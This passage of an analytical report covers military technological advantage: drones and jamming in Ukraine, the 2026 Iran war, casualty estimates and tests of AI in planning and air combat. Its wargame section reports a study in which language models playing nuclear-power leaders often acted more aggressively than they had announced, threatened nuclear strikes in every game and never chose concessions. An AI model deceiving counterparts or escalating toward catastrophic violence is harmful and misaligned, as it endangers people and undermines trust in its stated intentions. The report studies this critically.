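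Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, and William Perry, who ran weapons research under him, made the second bet in the late 1970s by funding sensors, guided weapons and stealth so that NATO could destroy Soviet tanks well behind the front. CNAS (2019), a Washington research centre, writes that the Soviets never matched American technology, and that the same advantage then gave the United States decisive overmatch against regional enemies for over two decades. This was the most successful of the bets, though NATO never fought the war it was meant for, because the Soviet Union collapsed first, for other reasons.

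The third offset strategy began in 2014, when the Pentagon turned to robotics, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence because China and Russia had caught up in guided missiles. Officials soon dropped the name but kept many of the projects. CNAS warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might be able to match American technology. The third strategy is also the easiest to copy, if Montgomery is right that rivals can get much of this technology from civilian firms.

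Many analysts now argue for mixing a few expensive weapons with many cheap ones instead of relying on quality alone. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, calls the cheap part "precise mass" because small drones can now be both accurate and numerous. The salvo model shows why a mix might work. Three ships that can each stop four missiles will stop a salvo of twelve. If twelve cheap drones fly with the missiles and the defenders cannot tell them apart, the ships stop only half of the 24, and six missiles get through, enough to disable all three ships at two hits each. If the defenders learn to recognise the drones, they can stop all twelve missiles again.

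So the mix has its own weakness against a near-peer. By Horowitz's theory, cheap weapons that need little reorganisation should spread fast, and the adaptation cycles in Ukraine's drone war suggest that they do. Cheap weapons also favour the side with the most factories. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of small autonomous weapons within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline.

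RUSI thinks American-led forces could still win "localised and temporary windows of air superiority" over the western Pacific. They would need to combine stealth fighters with older aircraft, better missiles and drones that fly alongside crewed jets. China showed several prototypes of such drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, when American ones had only just begun flight tests.

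## The wars in Ukraine and Iran, 2022–26

In Ukraine two large armies have spent almost five years copying and countering each other's weapons, and neither has won. Russia spent the autumn of 2026 trying to break through in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, and the fighting was heaviest around the town of Dobropillia. According to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026), the attempt had failed as of early December, and Ukrainian counter-attacks further north had pushed a Russian army back 12 to 15 km over several months. Both sides still had reserves, and American officials were mediating talks between them.

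The other war began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By December the large air strikes had stopped, but Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

Neither war is a clear case of near-peers fighting each other. In 2022 Ukraine had less than a third of Russia's population and roughly a tenth of its economic output. But it had a large army, plenty of room to retreat and rich supporters, whose weapons and money helped it replace its losses and adapt. Iran was far weaker than the United States and had no such backing.

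### Why Russia's air advantage did not last

In February 2022 Russian fighters outmatched Ukraine's MiG-29s and Su-27s. Tollast and Watling write that the Russian aircraft could blind Ukrainian radars, fire from further away and keep tracking a target while manoeuvring, and that Russian jamming cut off Ukrainian radios. If the war had been fought only between the two air forces, Ukraine would have lost decisively.

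Russia did not have the same lead over Ukraine's ground-based missiles. Surprise and careful planning let it suppress them in the first days, long enough for helicopters to land troops deep inside Ukraine. Then Ukrainian crews, who had moved many of their launchers shortly before the invasion, got their command network working again. Their missiles were worse than Russia's but good enough to hit Russian aircraft. During March Russian jets largely stopped flying deep into Ukrainian-held territory, so the advantage that might have decided the war lasted a few weeks at most. Tollast and Watling think Russia might have begun to regain access to that airspace if its pilots had been better trained.

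Russia later recovered part of the advantage. From early 2023 it fitted wings and satellite guidance to old Soviet bombs, so pilots could release them tens of kilometres behind the front, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian missiles. Russia dropped 198 guided bombs on 2 December 2026 alone, according to the Ukrainian count in UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). The bombs help Russian infantry take fortified towns, but they have not reopened Ukraine's airspace to Russian jets.

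### Guided rockets and shells against jamming

In late June 2022, Ukraine began using American-made HIMARS launchers, which fired satellite-guided rockets with a range of about 80 km. Within weeks they had hit dozens of Russian ammunition depots. Russia's quickest response was to split up the depots and move them back, which made truck journeys to the guns much longer. It had no similarly quick response at Kherson, where the rockets wrecked the bridges that supplied its troops west of the River Dnipro. Russia withdrew from the west bank in November.

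Jamming took longer to work. Russia had powerful jammers when the war began, but it had to spread them along the front and learn which signals to attack. From late 2022 the jammers increasingly pushed satellite-guided weapons off course, and the American Excalibur artillery shell was affected most. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research centre, told Congress in March 2024 that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. Ukrainian military assessments reported by the *Washington Post* that May also put the final rate below 10%, but described a decline over months. On Patt's figures, a gun crew went from needing one or two shells per hit to about 17, at around $100,000 each, and Ukraine stopped using them.

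The HIMARS rockets kept more of their value than the shell did. They carry a backup system that estimates their position from their own motion, and their warheads are large enough that a near miss often still works. Tollast and Watling expect an advantage to fall and then settle above zero. That fits the rockets well, but the shell lost nearly all of its advantage.

### From radio drones to fibre-optic cable

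In 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells, it began using large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target by watching video from an onboard camera. Within months, Russia was also using them in large numbers. Both sides then put small jammers on vehicles and in trenches to cut the radio link, and drone makers switched to other frequencies, sometimes every few weeks. In a RUSI study of February 2025, Watling and Nick Reynolds reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that small drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. Because each FPV drone cost only a few hundred dollars, the weapon was still cheap for the damage it did, even when most of the drones failed.

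Russia got around jamming by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which carried the video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Ukrainian troops recovered some of these drones in spring 2024, and that August Russia began using them in quantity in its own Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had just occupied. Over the winter the drones made the one good supply road to the Ukrainian troops nearly unusable, and in March 2025 Ukraine gave up most of the ground it held there. The drones were not the only reason, since Russia also had far more troops in Kursk.

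Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted well under a year, as Ukraine was making large numbers of its own by the spring of 2025. Jamming cannot stop the drones, so both armies have hung nets over kilometres-long stretches of road and issued shotguns to their infantry. The cable is heavy, it snags, and it reduces the weight of explosives the drone can carry.

Software can also help drones overcome jamming. Scharre (2026), an American defence analyst, reports that many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last several hundred metres on their own if they lose contact with the pilot. The Hornet is a $6,000 attack drone with a range of up to 150 km. According to *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), by the Washington research centre CSIS, it uses AI to recognise targets in its video, tell decoys from real vehicles by their shape, surface and heat, and steer itself through the final phase of its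 flight. Russia has responded partly by targeting Ukrainian drone operators, and its Rubikon drone unit has been effective at killing them and cutting their supply lines.

Neither side has a clear lead in mass. Ukraine can build about four million drones a year. Its General Staff counted 8,836 Russian attack drones on 2 December 2026, which would come to more than three million a year if that day was typical. Russia launched over 56,000 long-range drones in the first ten months of 2026, 35% more than in the same period of 2025.

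### Sea drones and the Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine's sea drones have given it a lasting advantage. Russia began the war with submarines, missile ships and landing ships in the Black Sea, while Ukraine had almost no navy. Shore-based Ukrainian missiles sank the Russian flagship *Moskva* in April 2022. On 29 October, Ukraine sent a group of drone boats carrying explosives into the fleet's main base at Sevastopol in Crimea. After a year of such attacks, and missile strikes on the base in September 2023, Russia moved much of the fleet about 300 km east to Novorossiysk. By then Ukraine had opened its own shipping route along the western coast without Russia's permission.

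According to Scharre, drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 Russian ships in two years and damaged dozens. A drone boat costs about $300,000, while a warship costs hundreds of millions.

Russia responded to Ukraine's drone boats by blocking harbour entrances, putting more machine guns on its ships, and sending helicopters and jets to hunt the boats. Ukraine then fitted some boats with anti-aircraft missiles, and said that they shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024 and a fighter in May 2025. Russia also built drone boats, but they did little good because Ukraine had no fleet for them to attack.

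Tollast and Watling point out that the boats mostly sank older vessels, and that large warships with an alert crew and working sensors could usually fight them off. But to blockade Ukraine, Russia had to keep ships at sea, where a crew could be caught off guard on any night. Ukraine could also threaten Russia's undefended merchant ships in return. CSIS judges that Ukrainian strikes have largely knocked the Russian navy out of the war, although it can still launch cruise missiles from a distance. Four years after the first big attack, Russia has not found an adequate answer. The advantage is narrow, since it does more to keep Russia from using the sea than to let Ukraine use its own ships there.

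### Counting the dead

Both governments treat their own losses as secret, and outsiders do not know them well. The best new evidence is a database that hackers took from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, in autumn 2026. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), produced with Mediazona, another independent Russian outlet, checked the database against other records and concluded that it was genuine. Rosstat denies that the hackers succeeded.

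| Who made the estimate | What it counts | Up to | Russian dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and the BBC's Russian Service | People confirmed by name | Early November 2026 | 285,881 |
| CSIS | Estimated battlefield deaths | June 2026 | 400,000–450,000 |
| The hackers | Deaths in the Rosstat data | August 2026 | 394,000–450,000 |
| Meduza and Mediazona | Registered deaths | September 2026 | 490,000 |
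| Meduza and Mediazona | Registered deaths and missing soldiers | September 2026 | Over 700,000 |

Most of the disagreement is over how many of the missing are dead. Drones often prevent soldiers from recovering bodies, and Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026) reports that Russia did not register hundreds of deaths from mid-2024 until 2026. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 missing Russians since 2023 and found that fewer than 10% later turned up alive. The higher figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, though some of the missing may be prisoners. Fakti.bg's *The Economist* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of an article in the magazine, gives a range of 374,000 to 770,000, which covers nearly every estimate.

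For Ukraine, the same summary cites the website UALosses, which lists 116,000 dead and 106,000 missing. Counting the missing as dead, and using Meduza's figure of 700,000 for Russia, the exchange ratio in deaths is about 3.2 to one in Ukraine's favour. CSIS's ranges give a ratio between 2.7 and 3.6. Russia's population was about 3.5 times Ukraine's in 2022, so if each side could draw on its people equally, Ukraine has been close to the ratio it needs but probably not above it. But Russia has not drawn on its people as heavily as Ukraine has. It relies mostly on paid volunteers, and CSIS estimates that in 2026 it recruited about 27,000 men a month while suffering 30,000 to 34,000 casualties. Many of the wounded return to duty, so the army may not be shrinking as fast as those figures suggest.

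CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian casualty in the first half of 2026, up from two to three for much of the war. It credits the rise largely to Ukraine's drones, including those that use AI. In January, CSIS put Ukrainian casualties at 500,000 to 600,000 up to the end of 2025, as Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine* (2026) reports. In July, it put them at 525,000 to 625,000 up to June. Dividing Russian casualties in those six months by the increase of 25,000 gives a ratio of 7.2 to 8.2. But that increase is uncertain because each estimate has a range of 100,000. If Ukraine had 50,000 casualties in those months, the ratio was about four.

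Factors other than drones could also have raised Russian losses. Early in 2026 SpaceX restricted Russian use of its Starlink satellite internet, which CSIS thinks worsened Russian command problems. Russia also chose to attack harder. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) connects the record losses of October and November with talks in Abu Dhabi, since Russia also intensified its attacks before earlier peace efforts. Ukraine's General Staff claims 54,400 Russian casualties for October, the most in any month, but outsiders can't verify its figures. Attacking tends to worsen an army's casualty ratio, whatever the quality of the two sides.

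Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it took in April and May 2026. It also had net losses in September and October, with October's at 27 square kilometres. Even at the spring's faster pace of about 200 square kilometres a month, Ukraine would need about 31 years to retake the 75,000 square kilometres that Russia still holds from the 2022 invasion.

### A new kind of war, or 1917 again

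Analysts disagree about whether drones have fundamentally changed land war. Those who think so point to a strip 20 to 40 km deep along the front, where drones detect and attack almost anything that moves. CSIS cites estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties. Russian commanders send men into this "kill zone" in groups of half a dozen or fewer, and neither army can safely mass tanks. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) also argue in *Stealth and Scale* that precise weapons used to need satellites, expensive aircraft and highly trained crews, but now a state with Ukraine's income can make them by the million. A cheap attack drone, they say, is worth launching even if only one in ten or one in five gets through.

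Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the changes in warfare seen in Ukraine were evolutionary. Tank losses were heavy but no worse than in the world wars. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year, and did so again in 1944, yet nobody concluded that the tank was obsolete. He also noted that the war in Ukraine had produced both rapid advances and stalemate with much the same weapons. Russia took about 115,000 square kilometres in under five weeks in 2022, and that September Ukraine broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv. In 2023 Ukraine attacked deep, well-manned defences in the south and gained little ground. Biddle attributes the difference to the defenders' depth and reserves, as he does for 1917 and 1918.

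Rates of advance since then have also resembled those of 1917. Russian forces took nearly two years to advance about 50 km and capture Pokrovsk, an average of 70 metres a day. In the opening weeks of the 2022 invasion, armies moved at 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day. CSIS compares this year's offensives on both sides with the Somme.

Most of the drones arrived after Biddle's essay, so his argument may no longer hold. In August 2024, when drones were already widespread over the main front, Ukraine attacked a thinly held stretch of the Russian border and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres in about two weeks, which supports Biddle. The evidence against him is that the kill zone now reaches far enough back to hit the reserves and supply trucks on which a defence in depth relies, and an attacker that broke through would have to supply its advance across the same ground. Nobody has broken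 a deep, well-manned position since 2022, which both theories predict.

In November 2023 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander, wrote in *The Economist* that the war had reached a stalemate like that of the First World War because the two sides were technologically equal, and that only a new technological leap would end it. Biddle attributes the stalemate to force employment rather than technology, but both explanations imply that a near-peer that learns as fast as its enemy will usually restore the deadlock.

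An unfinished war is good evidence of how quickly armies copy and counter weapons, because soldiers' accounts and wreckage show when each new weapon reached the front. But it is poor evidence of which advantage will matter in the end, because the armies hide whatever is working best, each side has reasons to exaggerate, and the outcome may depend on Russian money or American patience more than on drones. In 1917, a careful observer of the Western Front could have explained why neither side would ever break through, yet both sides broke through in 1918.

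### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

In Iran the gap in quality was very large from the first day. The United States had struck more than 13,000 targets by mid-April 2026, according to the Foreign Policy article *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), as summarised by CNAS. That is about 300 a day over roughly six weeks. The attackers also killed Iran's supreme leader.

The American military used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to an attack. According to Scharre, the tools included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These were built into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows analysts intelligence from many sources on one screen. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of such models in battle. They were presumably most useful when commanders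 redirected aircraft to new targets in mid-flight, which happened often.

None of this shows how much AI helped. Nobody has published a comparison with what human planners would have done in the same weeks, or the share of AI-ranked targets that turned out to be wrong. A count of targets also measures effort, and 1,000 targets could achieve more than 13,000 if they were better chosen. Wargame experiments can better answer the separate question of whether AI can plan well under controlled conditions. The war does show that AI helped choose targets and plan attacks under time pressure, in a large campaign that kept up a high pace.

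### What Iran could still do

Iran kept shooting back. Scharre reports that Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, on the ground at a base in the Gulf. They also struck five refuelling tankers and several ground radars. The United States has 15 E-3s left and will not have a replacement for years.

By June the United States, Israel and the Gulf states had shot down 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, but the Americans can't easily do this again. They had used about half of their Patriot interceptors and between 50 and 80% of their THAAD interceptors, which stop longer-range missiles. Scharre compares a $4 million Patriot with an Iranian Shahed drone that costs $35,000, or by some estimates $7,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the interceptor may be protecting something worth far more than either weapon, such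 as an E-3 radar plane. Running out of interceptors is a worse problem than their cost, and cheaper ones would help. The American Merops costs about $15,000, which is less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed but about twice the price of a $7,000 one.

Iran's most effective weapon was its position beside the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil shipments. Iran kept most ships out for months. The strait reopened after a ceasefire in June, but India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran was asking ships to register with it first. By the end of June, the United States and Iran had exchanged new strikes. In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, although The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that talks continued.

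In early December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, but Washington says the shipping lanes are open. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that the maritime data firm Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on ships in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and that oil still costs over 30% more than before the war. Iran claims, usually without evidence, that its mines keep hitting tankers. The American blockade hurts Iran badly. US Central Command said in November that it had stopped more than $30 billion of oil exports, though some oil still gets out.

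Trump argues that the blockade makes a deal unnecessary and that he could end the war quickly if he chose. After nine months, though, Iran's government still refuses American terms and insists on keeping its enriched uranium. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) judged in June that America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its promise to protect them. The strikes did not produce a decisive victory, even though Iran has far fewer resources than the United States.

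The war with Iran is some evidence about near-peers. If overwhelming air superiority could not end a much weaker country's will to fight, air strikes alone seem unlikely to end the will of a stronger one, which would have more missiles and could replace them faster. The interceptor figures support the same conclusion, since a war with China would use up interceptors sooner. But the comparison has limits. The United States did not invade, and Iran's leaders had more at stake, since they were fighting for survival while Americans were arguing about petrol prices. A near-peer would also have fleets, large air bases and satellites, which a side with better planning might find and hit to greater effect than scattered Iranian launchers.

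### Whether the American lead is ending

Scharre concludes from the two wars that the technological lead American forces have relied on since the Cold War is ending, because the United States has no discernible advantage in drones and AI, the technologies now changing war, and cannot gain one. Cheap drones need no special technology, and the US Army buys only about 50,000 a year. Chinese AI models, he says, trail the best American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train them on the American models' answers. He expects armed groups everywhere to soon have tools like those used against Iran.

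Scharre thinks the advantage goes to whoever first learns to use a shared technology well. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it gave the air force control of naval aviation. Scharre also cites Biddle's finding that the technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged less than three years. He wants Washington to keep the most advanced AI chips from China, because running AI across a whole military takes enormous computing power. He thinks such controls, together with limits on releasing the most powerful models, might extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

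The Iranian evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The E-3 and the tankers were lost to missiles, which Iran has been building for decades, and the aircraft were parked within range. Their loss reflects poor American judgment at least as much as new technology. His case on AI is stronger, but it concerns who has the models rather than who has practice using them, and the United States is so far the only country known to have used large language models to plan a major air campaign. China can probably obtain models nearly as good, but it has had no recent war in which to practise with them. How useful that practice is depends on how much the models improve the plans.

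## Tests of AI in wargames and military planning

The air campaign against Iran provided no comparison between AI and human planners, but controlled tests can. Armed forces and researchers have tested AI systems against staff officers on planning problems, against each other in simulated crises, and against pilots in air combat. Most of these tests measure speed and tactics. Few require strategic judgment, and even fewer include an opponent who can learn.

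### Planning against the clock

The most direct comparisons of AI and human planners come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies build planning tools, and the tools and a group of officers each produce "courses of action", or alternative plans to carry out a mission, for the same problems. Evaluators then judge whether each plan would work.

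| Experiment | Officers without AI | With AI tools | Share of plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, August 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officers and AI about equal; one tool 70% |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | Officers 48%; best AI tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | 5 or 6 taskings in that time, by one officer's account | Not published |

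In DASH-2, human planners and AI had to plan strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude gave their planning times at a conference. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* says the AI was roughly 400 times faster, which is right per plan, but it delivered its first batch of plans 120 times faster. The general warned that the AI plans were not necessarily workable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an official press release a few days earlier.

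A tool that generates many plans can also leave officers with more bad ones to weed out. The Department of Defense reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If only 70% were valid, the lowest rate the department mentions, an officer would have to reject about 90 per problem. The department added that one change to the algorithm of the tool with that rate would have raised it above 90%.

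DASH-3 produced the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved, gives the official figures. Six companies and one in-house team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included routine ones, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting warship.

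The comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97% is the best score among the seven tools, while the 48% is for the officers as a group, and the Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best officers. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director. Most participants had trained for air operations only, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. The developers of the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package so that their software could read it.

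Those caveats don't fully explain the gap. People in war also face unfamiliar problems while tired, and the officers' main failing was forgetting or misremembering parts of a 20-page briefing, which software doesn't do. But the briefing included each weapon's probability of defeating its target, and Russian jamming quickly lowered that probability for guided shells in Ukraine. Software that remembers a briefing perfectly will still plan badly if the enemy has made its figures outdated.

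The value of generating plans faster depends on how long the other steps take. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for turning a problem into an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would save about 8% of the time. In May 2026 the Air Force therefore combined tools from three companies in an experiment called MASH. The first identified what had appeared on the battlefield, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third produced plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes an air battle manager who said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. This is one person's account, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

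In all of these problems, the officers received the "commander's intent" and had to find a way to carry it out, so somebody else had already decided whether to fight, where and for what. The published scores also rate the plans themselves, not how they fared against an enemy who reacted. That may be changing. The DASH experiment of July 2026 changed the rules of engagement while the teams were working, and Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments are moving towards game theory and problems with no perfect answer. The article gives no performance figures.

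*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024), an earlier US Army study, used a different set-up. It gave a language model excerpts from military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. The model produced plans within seconds, and a commander could then ask for changes. Goecks tested it in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, against an expert human and against software trained by trial and error. Playing out the plans in a game is a better test than asking a panel to rate them, as long as the game's combat resembles real combat.

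### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

A crisis between two states requires more judgment than planning an air strike, because each side has to decide how far to go and guess what the other will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

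Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice at random with a more violent one and revealed the change only to the side that had made the choice.

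| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% |

Which model looked like the best strategist depended on whether the game had a time limit. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost to both rivals despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. When a deadline would turn a losing position into a final defeat, it escalated sharply near the end and usually won.

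GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against rivals, but the pattern is probably more than luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among those games, it would have lost all four open-ended ones about 3% of the time. It is less clear that deadlines caused the pattern. Payne concedes that they were tied to particular scenarios, and a resource dispute with a time limit differs from an alliance crisis without one in other ways too.

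The models could adapt to each other within a game, but mostly did so badly. Claude Sonnet 4's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had this record in memory but did not adjust. Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when it held nearly all the territory it needed for total victory. In its written assessment, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

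In another game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 struck that turn. The models often identified a danger correctly and then predicted that it would not happen, as the French command did with the Ardennes in 1940.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and both did in 95% of them. After an opponent used or threatened nuclear weapons, models de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, on the fourth turn. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

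Payne had no human players for comparison, so human leaders might have done no better. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China with both language models and national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive and more sensitive to how the scenario was worded. The models also failed to distinguish between different kinds of opponent. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

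The best evidence that AI can show better judgment than people in a strategic contest still comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. All units are equally strong, so nobody can win through better weapons. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had little chance to look for its weaknesses.

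In Payne's games between copies of the same model, neither side had better judgment. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. One game per model is weak evidence, but equal judgment did not reliably lead to stalemate, because when both sides move at once, one can guess the other's move correctly.

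OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since Payne's study, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were not their makers' most capable models even when Payne published. The newer models may forecast opponents better, but Payne's results can't show whether they have also become more willing to concede. The models' styles may change less than their skill, though. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemma games by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, an older generation of models showed similar differences, with OpenAI's too cooperative against hostile opponents and Google's the most ruthless.

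### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a tournament of simulated dogfights. Software from Heron Systems, a small American company, came first among eight entrants and then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The fights were one against one, with guns only, and the software always received the other aircraft's exact position. It also attacked head-on at distances that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The pilot changed his tactics in the last fight and survived longer, but he had little time to study his opponent in five short fights.

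Tests then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software first flew in December 2022. In September 2023 the software flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, passing within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit but did not have to take over. DARPA did not publish who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests how much work it takes to move from a simulator to a real aircraft.

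Fighters now usually attack each other with long-range missiles, so dogfights with guns are rare. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI in long-range combat. Their software flew a Gripen E fighter through simulated engagements, one of them against a real Gripen, and told the pilot when to fire. The companies released no comparison with human pilots.

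China has run similar trials. In 2021 its armed forces' newspaper reported that an AI opponent had shot down Fang Guoyu, a prize-winning fighter pilot, in a simulator. Fang said it was easy to beat at first but learned from each fight and used his own best moves against him. None of these trials tested strategic judgment, since the only task was to win an individual fight. They do suggest that neither country could easily keep an advantage in AI pilots, because both were training such software within about a year of each other.

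### Chinese officers on AI command

Chinese military writers have long expected AI to take command and make decisions alongside human officers, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes this assumption in a debate within the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, about a coming form of "intelligentized" war. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI to play the supreme commander in large computer wargames, and had confined it to the laboratory.

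*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, is the fullest recent survey. It covers more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A major general wrote of systems that allow "instant kills". Two officers from an air defence brigade proposed a method like a taxi app, in which commanders would issue a list of targets and software would assign each one to the weapon best suited to it at that moment.

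AI appeals to the PLA partly because the PLA doubts its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues expect it to turn to more advanced AI for help with these failings. If that worked, AI would help the army with the weaker officers most and would narrow the other side's lead in judgment.

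The same writers are fairly sober about the risks. They first point to a lack of data, because China has little recent experience of complex air combat or underwater warfare from which software could learn. Some propose to fill the gap with artificial data, but software trained on a simulator's output also learns the simulator's mistakes. Others worry about hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce, and about enemies who feed the software fake signals, maps and videos. One article predicted that AI would change the nature of the fog of war, and another warned of "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking at anything the software has not shown them.

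The writers also want officers who understand AI well enough to question it. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that users have to set clear lines of accountability because a model cannot take responsibility for what it recommends. Chinese experts had raised such doubts before. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected their concerns from 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022.

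Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI in warehouses and supply, but only concepts for using it to speed up combat decisions. They caution that what journals describe may differ from practice, and the PLA may keep its best results secret. They also found little about the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, although classified journals may cover it. Payne's games make that omission worrying, and it would matter most if both sides used AI models to advise their leaders in the same crisis.

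### Why a simulated win may not carry over

Software that plays a simulation well has learned that simulation's rules, and the attrition models show how much can depend on those rules. A planner trained in a simulator that uses the square law would learn to beat a larger fleet by attacking it in parts, as Nelson did at Trafalgar. If real losses follow the linear law, the same attack would destroy the planner's own fleet, and the decision to fight would be a mistake even if the planner executed its tactics perfectly.

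Fitting Lanchester's laws to data from Kursk and the Ardennes did not settle which law holds on land, so a simulator's designers have to choose one on weak evidence. Most forecasts of coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were far too high, and an AI planner trained on the same assumptions might well have advised against the attack.

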